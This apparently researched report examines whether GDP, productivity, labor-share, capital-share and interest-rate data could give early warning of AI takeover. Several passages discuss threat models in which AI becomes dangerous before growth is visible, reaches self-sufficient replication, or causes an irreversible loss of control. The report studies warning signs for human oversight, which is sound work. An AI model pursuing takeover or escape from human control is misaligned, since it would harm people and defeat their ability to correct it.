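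The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a programmer, and agents that finish a task on their own. Developers who had adopted all three made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, and submitted 2.5 times as many sets of changes for review. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

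Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the people who still review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so the two are strong complements. A one-stage version of their model, with equal weights and both inputs starting at one, is

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³]^(−1/3)

If code rises 2.8-fold and human work stays the same, output rises 24 percent. With unlimited code, it would rise 26 percent. In this model, programmers have already had nearly all the benefit of faster coding, so even a much better coding system would hardly change the number of releases. If AI took over the reviewing as well, the limit would disappear. AI's abilities could therefore improve steadily while output stayed almost flat and then rose sharply.

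A release doesn't necessarily add to GDP either. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen. Either the extra apps are poor or customers haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes the code AI companies write for their experiments. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI takeover. The study covers the industry where AI is most advanced, so delays in other industries could be longer.

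National totals dilute early productivity gains. The Kansas City Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, notes that these gains often start in a few industries when a major technology spreads. If an industry that produces 2 percent of output became 20 percent more productive in a year, total growth would rise by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Why productivity can fall first

Firms usually have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive. They clean up their data, retrain staff and redesign jobs, and national accounts mostly don't count the results as output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity therefore dips, or grows too slowly, before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

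Suppose a bakery makes 100 loaves an hour. In the first year its staff spend 5 percent of their time reorganizing around AI, and production drops to 95 loaves. In the second year they are still reorganizing, but AI has begun to help, and they make 98. In the third year everyone returns to baking and they make 110. Measured productivity falls 5 percent, rises 3 percent and then rises 12 percent. If statisticians counted the reorganization as output worth five loaves an hour, productivity would be flat in the first year, then rise 3 percent and 7 percent. The official figures therefore understate productivity growth when the bakery starts reorganizing and overstate it when the reorganization ends.

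The usual precedent is computers, which the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in US output per hour averaged about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and then roughly doubled, about nine years after Solow's remark. Electricity took much longer, affecting productivity nearly a century after electric current was first generated in the 1830s (San Francisco Fed, 2026).

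These cases probably set an upper limit on the delay for AI. The century for electricity starts with a laboratory discovery, before anyone sold power stations or motors, whereas firms can get a new AI model over the internet on the day of its release. AI may also do some of the reorganizing. But the J-curve is hard to use as a forecast, because a government can't tell from weak early productivity alone whether firms are still learning to use a technology or the technology isn't very useful.

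### How national accounts treat AI

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue in *Measuring the AI Economy* that even after firms have reorganized and use AI heavily, most of this activity would be hard to find in the national accounts. Spending on AI is scattered across cloud computing, software, professional services and dozens of other categories. Most AI services are also intermediate inputs, like the flour a bakery buys, so they net out of GDP. And statisticians are not used to quality improving so fast.

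To measure the AI sector directly, Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much electricity US data centers use. They use the power needs of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the hourly price of renting one. The computing would have cost $37 billion to rent in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, whether or not anyone paid that price. A separate estimate from worldwide chip sales is broadly similar once they allow for its wider coverage.

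Next they adjust for quality. The cheapest model at a given level of test performance cost about 97 percent less per token after a year, a 35-fold improvement. But models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer, which reduces the improvement to 16-fold, equivalent to a deflator that falls 94 percent a year. Spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025, so the real output of AI services grew roughly 39-fold (2.4 × 16). They estimate that the other half of the computing, used for research and training, produced nearly nine times as much as the year before. Overall, quality-adjusted AI production grew 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025.

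The size of these numbers depends on some strong assumptions:

- Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide computing between serving customers and research, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split.
- They combine estimated costs with a deflator based on selling prices, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly constant.
- A model that scores better on a test may be no more useful to a customer. They consider this link uncertain, and point out that people also use powerful models for simple jobs.

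A proposed measure called AI GDP treats the AI sector as an island that imports electricity and labor, exports AI services, and invests in new models. The island's GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US scheduled passenger airlines. Valued in 2023 dollars, the same year's output comes to $31 trillion, which is about the size of the entire US economy and far more than anyone would have paid for it.

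### What AI would add to growth if it were final output

A similar problem arises in calculating AI's contribution to growth. Suppose that all AI production counted as final output and that the rest of the economy was worth $30 trillion in both 2024 and 2025. Statisticians could calculate growth at 2024 prices, at 2025 prices, or with a Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the growth factors from the first two methods. The US accounts use Fisher indexes.

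| Prices used as weights | Points added to 2025 growth by all AI production | Points added by AI services alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 2025 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fisher | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The computing behind 2025's AI output cost $219 billion, but that output would be worth $2.1 trillion at 2024 prices. At 2025 prices, 2024's output is worth about $15 billion instead of $90 billion, so even a huge proportional increase adds little. Both calculations use the same spending and the same improvement in quality.

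The Fisher figure is close to Korinek and McKelvey's own upper bound. They estimate that AI would have added 2 points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if the quality gains had passed straight into final output. But when a price falls 94 percent in a year, the Fisher result depends heavily on how the weights are chosen. If AI production grew steadily through the year and statisticians updated the weights every quarter, the figure would drop to about 1.6 points.

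Official GDP includes almost none of this quality improvement directly, and a better deflator would not change that for AI services sold to firms. Say the bakery spends $1 million a year on AI, and statisticians decide this year's AI is 16 times better than last year's. At last year's prices, the AI company's output rises from $1 million to $16 million. But the bakery's purchases rise by the same $15 million, which statisticians subtract from the bakery's value added. The adjustment makes the AI company look more productive and the bakery less productive, and GDP stays the same.

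A deflator would matter for AI that households or governments buy, for exports and for investment in models. Many households use free versions, which standard revenue-based measures leave out. National accounts count a company's own research as investment, but generally only at cost. Data center construction shows up fairly directly, but it reflects preparation for using AI and would look much the same whether the AI turned out to be harmless, useless or dangerous.

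Korinek and McKelvey do not think this mismeasurement materially changes the headline figures today. Economists who studied the same question for the internet concluded that statistics did miss some of its value, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to differ because it may replace workers as well as help them. So far, buyers have compared each model with last year's cheaper one. Once AI competes with people, buyers may compare its price with a wage, and the price could stop falling so fast. Growth in AI output would then show up in GDP much more directly, perhaps quite suddenly.

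That is a reasonable guess, but the figures could behave differently. Competition between AI companies could keep driving prices down toward the cost of computing even after AI had replaced many workers. The gains would then reach GDP through whatever extra goods and services the companies' customers produced.

### Publication and revision

Publication is the shortest delay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis releases its first estimate of US GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends (BEA, 2026). It updates the estimate after 60 and 90 days, again every fall, and more thoroughly about every five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes productivity almost as quickly. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported the third-quarter figure on November 5.

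Early estimates can change a lot. Twenty days after that productivity figure came out, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than first estimated. The productivity figure had relied on the earlier data.

Between 2000 and 2024, the first and third estimates of quarterly GDP growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, and the gap has become smaller since 2014. The average difference between the first estimate and the latest one is larger, at 1.2 to 1.3 points, according to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). The early estimates got the direction of GDP growth right 95 percent of the time, but they correctly showed whether growth was above, near or below its trend only about 78 percent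 of the time. Spotting a mild acceleration depends on that comparison with the trend.

Revisions can also reach back several years. BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* shows that the September 2026 update opened figures from the first quarter of 2021 onward to revision. Sometimes the underlying data don't exist. Nobody collected October's consumer prices during the 2025 government shutdown, so BEA had to estimate them, according to tEDmag's *BEA Releases 4th Quarter and FY 2025 GDP*.

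### How long economists took to notice the 1990s

The acceleration in US productivity that began around 1996 shows how long recognition can take. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth given each winter by the Congressional Budget Office, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and a survey of professional forecasters.

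| Estimate of long-run growth, percent a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Three years into the boom, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had raised its estimate of productivity growth by a tenth of a percentage point. Economists had been just as slow to recognize the slowdown that began around 1973. The Council lowered its estimate in steps, reaching 1.5 percent only in 1979.

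In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich tested whether a better method would have helped. Their statistical model assumes that trend productivity growth switches between 2.9 percent and 1.3 percent. It estimates the probability of each rate from productivity, hourly pay and consumer spending, which should share the same long-run trend. In an accompanying technical paper, they found that productivity data alone could not identify the switches.

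A test on the figures available each August in the 1990s found that the model would have given a first sign of the productivity acceleration within a year and a conclusive one within two. Most economists weren't convinced that the faster growth would last until they saw productivity hold up during the 2001 recession, so the model would have identified the change several years earlier.

The model's later record is less encouraging. For about a year from mid-2005, it signaled a slowdown because pay was growing slowly. Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm after statisticians revised pay upward. But the signal may have been correct, since the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) places the high-growth period in the mid-1990s and early 2000s and describes the 2010s as a long stretch of low growth.

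The model's reliance on pay would be a particular weakness if AI began to replace workers. Pay would then lag behind productivity, and the falling labor share could show up in the model as weak productivity growth. The model also has only two growth regimes, so if growth rose to 10 percent, it could at most assign a 100 percent probability to the 2.9 percent regime.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed reran a similar model using only data through 1997. The estimated probability of a high-growth regime was rising but well short of certainty, even though they used revised figures, which are clearer than those available at the time. The model's results for the end of 2025 are similarly ambiguous, with a probability of 57 percent using labor productivity and 21 percent using total factor productivity.

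### Small and large accelerations

Part of this slowness is unavoidable, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose annual growth varies randomly around a known trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the trend then rises for good. Economists want evidence at the one-sided 5 percent level, meaning that so high an average would occur by chance only one time in 20 if nothing had changed. The number of years before the expected average crosses that line is

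years = (1.645 × 1.5 ÷ rise in trend growth)²

At that point the chance of having detected the change is only 50 percent, so the table also shows how long it takes to reach 80 percent.

| Rise in trend growth, points | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12.4 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

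A result below one year means that the first annual figure would be enough to confirm the rise. The first row is the rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent that Syverson considered, which could take a generation to confirm this way. A one-point rise takes about six years, and an eight-point rise takes one year.

The calculation's assumptions mostly make detection look faster than it would be. It assumes that economists know the true trend, which they don't, and it leaves out revisions to the data. Growth also bounces back after recessions, so a single very good year could be a recovery. A single quarter is even weaker evidence, because Kahn and Rich found that annualized productivity growth had been above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters since 1947. But using several data series at once, as they did, can reveal a change sooner.

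People may also react more slowly than the test allows. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely matched how economists revised their forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s. Each year, the estimate of long-run growth moves about 11.5 percent of the way toward the growth just observed. If growth jumped from 2 to 10 percent and stayed there, the estimate would reach 2.9 percent after one year and 4.5 percent after three. Economists would presumably drop the rule once the figures became that strange, but a government shouldn't count on that happening in the first few months.

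National statistics reveal an explosive acceleration in growth quickly but a mild one slowly. Both sides of the argument about AI takeover accept that growth of 30 percent would be noticed. They disagree about what comes before it, especially how long growth would be unusual enough to detect while AI is still unable to take over.

In Christiano's simple economies, growth rises gradually. With a trend of 3 percent and the same amount of noise, a single year's growth has to reach about 5.5 percent to pass the test. Growth passes that mark about three years before the start of the year in which world output doubles if AI output triples every year, and about two years before if it quadruples. Either would be useful warning, provided that AI became dangerous only near the end of that period. In the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Byrnes, AI becomes dangerous before growth passes through this range,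 so better statistics would not help.

The evidence from programming gives some support to the idea that the middle range could be short, because the tasks people still do can limit output until AI takes over those too. But industries would probably reach that point in different years, and the more their timing varied, the more gradually total growth would rise.

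## What output, productivity and the labor share showed as AI advanced

In the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI systems passed the US medical licensing and bar exams, reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI advanced much less at physical work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that AI and robots still struggled to fold laundry in May 2026. US growth and productivity have stayed within their usual range, but the labor share has fallen to a record low.

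### Growth and productivity

U.S. GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the second quarter's 2.2 percent. BEA also measures the economy by adding up everyone's income, and that method showed 4.4 percent growth, so the strong quarter was probably real. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes part of the latest upward revision to AI construction and software.

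Quarterly GDP growth varies too much to mean much by itself. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, it was about 2.2 percent, compared with an average of 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The four-quarter rate uses a slightly old first-quarter figure of 2.1 percent, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). The same release put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the agency later raised to 2.2. A revision of the same size to the first quarter would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the four-quarter rate. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the last quarter of 2026.

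Productivity grew fast in the third quarter, but Newsroom America reported that manufacturing output per hour rose at an annualized rate of only 0.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for the full year at 2.1 percent, and it will probably raise that figure now that the Bureau of Economic Analysis has raised its GDP estimate. If the whole GDP revision belongs to the business sector and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth for the year would be about 2.4 percent, which is still ordinary.

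### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money on data centers or when people who use AI produce more, and these two kinds of growth mean very different things.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annualized 12.7 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew 37.4 percent, and investment in software grew 9.6 percent. But much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, imports by $7 billion, and GDP by $3 billion. James Hamilton, who writes for Econbrowser, therefore calls AI's contribution big before subtracting imports and more modest afterward.

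Hamilton doesn't say how much the AI build-out contributed to growth, but business investment gives a rough ceiling. It is about a seventh of US GDP, so its 12.7 percent growth contributed about 1.8 of the quarter's 3.4 percentage points of GDP growth. That figure includes trucks, oil wells and drug research as well as AI, and doesn't subtract imports. The build-out's direct contribution was therefore probably well under half of the quarter's growth. Its net effect may be smaller still, because some of the money and labor would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Home building shrank at a 3.3 percent rate, which Rainey attributes partly to competition from data centers.

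Gains from using AI should appear as faster growth in output per hour, above all in industries that don't make AI. The yearly productivity figures contain no clear sign of these gains. Low adoption may be part of the reason. AI Frontiers cites US Census Bureau data in which fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors had implemented AI. A government looking for signs of powerful AI in the strong third quarter would mainly have found evidence that investors expect it.

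### The labor share's record low

The labor share looks less ordinary. In nonfarm businesses, it peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 and was 63.9 percent in early 2000. After 2010 it mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It was 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that it then fell to 52.8 percent, the lowest level in a series that goes back to 1947.

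The labor share probably fell again in the third quarter. It equals unit labor costs (what businesses pay workers per unit of output) divided by the price of that output. Unit labor costs fell at an annualized 0.7 percent while prices across the economy rose about 2 percent, which implies that the labor share dropped 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points in the quarter.

A broader measure shows a similar result. Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of all US income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. This figure is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure partly because it counts no self-employment income as pay.

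The timing makes AI a doubtful explanation for most of the fall in the labor share. About 9 of the 13 points lost since 1960 had gone by the time the share settled into its post-2010 range. On the recent fall, Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that companies' return on capital was higher after the pandemic than before it. That shift began before most firms had access to useful AI. Some researchers nevertheless think AI is already holding down pay. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) points out that corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Firms replacing workers with AI could explain that rise, but so could firms raising prices or selling many chips to data centers.

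### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to read such figures in a 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Nordhaus used "singularity" to mean that computing and AI cross some boundary, after which improvements spread through the economy ever faster and growth rises rapidly. He listed six signs of a singularity and concluded that one was not near.

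The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes a successor, the Transformation Tracker, which keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs. The tracker is part of a wider project that the lab launched in June 2026 with *AI Economic Indicators*.

| Nordhaus's sign | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labor with capital | Dropped, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
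| Productivity growth rises | Kept |
| The capital share rises | Kept |
| Capital grows faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate | Dropped, because transformation could push the ratio either way |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Kept |
| More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts | Dropped for now, because nobody regularly publishes estimates |

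The fourth sign, a rising ratio of capital to output, fails because output can eventually grow faster than capital. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital for every $100 of annual output. It builds data centers before they are very useful, so capital rises to $360 and output to $105, and the ratio goes from 3 to about 3.4. Later, machines become able to do nearly everything, and $720 of capital produces $360 of output. The ratio is now 2, so a government waiting for it to rise would miss the transformation.

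Stanford adds growth in total output and in output per hour, real interest rates, energy use, electricity generation and two measures of how much production depends on labor. It includes interest rates because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. For its 12 indicators, the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators". The tracker was therefore built to recognize a transformation rather than to give warning of one, let alone of a takeover.

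### How the tracker decides what is unusual

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight line to data that usually run from 1997 through 2019, then measures how far and for how long the series tends to stray from it. The lab then generates many artificial histories that stray in the same way, fits a new line to each to allow for errors in the original line, and simulates what would follow after 2019. Finally, it ranks the latest one-year average of the real data among the simulated averages.

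A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else as neutral. The lab first converts a share s, such as the capital share, to ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), because a share can't go above 100 percent and the simulations need a measure with no upper limit.

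These were the readings on July 1, 2026:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, TFP and energy use; both measures of dependence on labor |
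| Contradictory | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation overall, but the readings leaned toward it. If nothing had changed, the 12 indicators should have produced on average 0.6 strong readings, 1.8 mild ones and 2.4 contradictory ones. Instead there were two strong readings, four mild ones and no contradictory ones. If the indicators were unrelated, six or more strong or mild readings would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But they are closely related. For example, three of them describe the makeup of the capital stock, so one burst of spending on computers could move several at once.

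The method also makes strong readings easier to get because its simulated values after 2019 vary around the level the trend had reached in 2010 instead of continuing the trend. Suppose the capital share was 40 percent in 2010, had long been rising by a quarter of a point a year, and typically strays 1.5 points from its trend. In a simplified version of the test, strong evidence begins at 40 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 42.5 percent. If the old trend simply continued, the share would reach that level around 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and would be 44 percent in 2026, well inside the strong category.

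Stanford made this choice deliberately. It means that a series with a long decline has to recover before it counts as evidence, and that a trend's persistence counts too. This makes sense if automation has been transforming the economy for decades and AI is its latest stage, but it is much less helpful for finding out whether AI has recently become dangerous. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. The capital share's rise has older causes that don't require AI.

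### Production that no longer needs labor

The measure most relevant to takeover is the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. The rest goes to workers.

In the bread country, a $100 million sale of bread includes $50 million of flour, which includes $30 million of wheat. Suppose owners of capital get $15 million at the farm, $12 million at the mill and $13 million at the bakery. The share for any product is

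network-adjusted share = own capital income ÷ sales + Σ (spending on input ÷ sales × that input's network-adjusted share)

where Σ means adding up over all inputs. For wheat it is 15 ÷ 30, or 50 percent. For flour it is 12 ÷ 50 + (30 ÷ 50) × 50 percent, or 54 percent. For bread it is 13 ÷ 100 + (50 ÷ 100) × 54 percent, or 40 percent.

If robots took over the whole bakery, all $50 million of its value added would go to its owners. The bakery's own capital share would be 100 percent, but the network-adjusted share for bread would be 77 percent, because farmers and millers would still earn wages. The network-adjusted share reaches 100 percent only when nobody in the supply chain does paid work. If the product is a machine that can make more machines, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats 100 percent as a complete loop of self-replication, which is close to the condition Cotra set for a self-sufficient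 AI population.

The tracker follows the share for electronics and the highest share in any industry. In July 2026 the electronics share was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share was flat and below a peak from earlier in the century. Neither trend suggests that machines are close to reproducing themselves without people.

A chipmaker that doubled its prices would raise this measure without automating anything, just as it would raise the ordinary capital share. A high share also does not necessarily mean near-independence from human labor. If wages were only 2 percent of the cost of chips but went to technicians whom no machine could replace, production would stop without them. A low share would not rule out an AI that governed through people.

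### What economists expect by 2030

Most economists would not be surprised if AI became much more capable and economic growth stayed near its current rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026.

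The economists gave a 47 percent chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario, in which it completes coding tasks that take a person five days and runs partly autonomous laboratories. They gave 14 percent to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined 62 percent, compared with the economists' 61.

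Yet the economists' central forecast was growth of about 2.5 percent a year. Many pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. Others mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and chip factories. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050. The median is one percentage point above their central forecast, and economists would need about six years for an even chance of detecting that rise. If the median economist is right, AI that outperforms people at most office and factory work could exist for that long before the change was clear in GDP. The change might appear sooner in employment, because in the same scenario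 the economists expected labor force participation to drop from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent by 2030.

These are opinions about an economy nobody has seen, and 3.5 percent is hard to reconcile with robots that do nearly all industrial work. The survey also closed nine months before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the economists might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. But their answers show that someone who shared their views could conclude little from ordinary growth.

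### How each position reads the record

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that skeptics of a large economic effect from AI were "winning on points". Firms were adopting AI slowly, wage gaps between occupations were not closing, and patents per researcher had not picked up. Acemoglu, a leading skeptic, forecasts that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years. AI's success in mathematics is only weak evidence against this forecast, because he expects AI to do well at tasks with an objective measure of success. Mathematics has one, since a computer can check a proof, but nursing and teaching do not. The predicted effect is also too small to confirm from growth figures. It amounts to 0.07 points a year, while growth varies by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it would take more than a thousand years to have an even chance of detecting it.

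People who expect explosive growth are making predictions about the 2030s. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla and its head of data Yafah Edelman thought AI could roughly double growth rates by 2030 and bring growth of 10 percent a year by 2035. They also discussed whether AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and it did so in little more than one. So AI has advanced faster in mathematics than they expected, but it is too early to test their growth forecast.

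The growth figures are slightly harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. In the simple economy where AI output triples every year, growth is about 6 percent four years before the doubling year. US growth of around 2 percent suggests that any such doubling is at least five years away, or that it will come more suddenly than in that economy. The longer timeline would leave time for a warning, but it fits poorly with Christiano's recent estimates of how soon superintelligence may arrive. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to come first, so they can more easily reply that it has barely started.

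Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky expected ordinary figures at this stage, but they deserve little credit for that because Acemoglu did too. Suppose someone who thought growth would come first had given a visible acceleration by now a 20 percent chance, and someone who thought takeover would come first had given it 2 percent. Its absence would move an undecided observer from even odds to about 55 percent for takeover first and 45 percent for growth first. Neither side made a prediction for the period up to 2026 that would have shifted the odds much further.

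The labor share is the one series that has moved in the direction Kulveit and colleagues fear. Suppose again that people could no longer reverse the process once the labor share fell below 30 percent. At its average rate of decline since 2000, about 0.4 points a year, it would take more than 50 years to fall that far from 52.8 percent. If it kept falling by 0.9 points every quarter, as it did in the spring of 2026, it would take a little over six years. The faster rate is based on the difference between two estimates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics can still revise.

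## Interest rates, market prices and AI revenue as earlier signals

Investors set prices by what they expect, so prices can move years before output does. Basil Halperin, an economist who studies AI and interest rates, contrasts market prices with wages in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He says wages won't collapse until machines can do the work, but anyone who lends to the US government for 30 years has to consider what the economy will be like over that time. AI revenue measures sales that have already happened, but it could also give early warning because it can grow a hundredfold while it is still too small to affect GDP growth.

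### Why a boom and an extinction would both raise interest rates

The real interest rate, r, is what lenders earn after inflation. Suppose a household is deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year. It will get back 1 + r dollars, but those dollars are worth less to it than dollars today, for three reasons. People are impatient, at a rate economists call ρ. The household may be dead, with probability δ. And if its consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar will matter less to it. Economists usually assume that when consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ percent. Saving the dollar and spending it are equally attractive when

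(1 − δ) × (1 + r) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small numbers, this is close to

r = ρ + γg + δ

If the interest rate were lower than this, people would rather spend or borrow than lend, and the shortage of lenders would push the rate up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this standard result to AI. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 30 percent a year would mean a real interest rate of 31 percent. Economists disagree about γ, so the table keeps ρ at 1 percent and shows three values of γ.

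| What people expect | Real rate, γ = 0.5 | Real rate, γ = 1 | Real rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 2% growth, 2% yearly chance of extinction | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% growth, 2% yearly chance of extinction | 8% | 13% | 23% |

When γ is 1, a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the rate from 3 to 5 percent. Growth of 4 percent with no extinction risk would also raise it to 5 percent, so nobody could tell from the rate alone whether investors expected faster growth or a risk of extinction.

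The table assumes that everyone is certain about the future. Suppose instead that γ is 1 and that investors are pricing a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. They think growth will either stay at 2 percent or jump to 10 percent after the first decade. The payment matters much more to them if growth stays low, because they will have less money, so the low-growth case largely determines the price. The next table shows the 30-year rate for different probabilities of the boom and, separately, of extinction within the 30 years.

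| Probability investors give the event | 30-year real rate if it is a boom | 30-year real rate if it is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |

Even a 10 percent chance of extinction would add only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. By comparison, real rates rose by two or three points in the four years after the pandemic low, and Halperin thinks this was probably because central banks were fighting inflation. So an ordinary 30-year rate suggests that investors don't confidently expect an upheaval, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is small.

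Short-term rates would respond more strongly to a near-term danger. In September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 15 percent over three years. If investors agreed and took loss of control to mean extinction, this would add about 5.4 points to a three-year real rate. In mid-October, the two-year Treasury yield was 4.77 percent even before subtracting inflation (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Central banks strongly influence rates this short, but investors in general don't seem to share Christiano's estimate.

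### Evidence and exceptions

Chow and colleagues tested whether real rates follow expected growth. Earlier researchers mostly had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, but Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Real rates were higher when expected growth was higher, and higher 10-year rates tended to precede a decade of faster growth. Rates also rose when valuable new patents raised growth expectations, which is better evidence that expected growth affects rates rather than the reverse.

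This evidence covers fairly ordinary growth. The main regressions exclude cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the results mostly hold when those cases are included. A jump to 30 percent growth is far outside the range that could be tested.

The theory also has exceptions. AI might bring new goods, such as life-extending medicines, and people might save to buy them. Halperin considers this one of the best objections, but thinks people whose incomes grew 30 percent a year could probably buy the medicine without saving.

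Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption next year is equally likely to rise 40 percent or fall 20 percent. Average growth is 10 percent. If that growth were certain, the risk-free rate would be above 20 percent, but with this uncertainty it is about −2.5 percent, because people are so eager to protect themselves against the bad outcome. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find a milder version of this effect. They infer from technology companies' investment plans that long-run growth will average about 7 percent a year, but that growth is so uncertain that the risk-free rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. If they are right, investors could expect growth to more than double while interest rates hardly rose.

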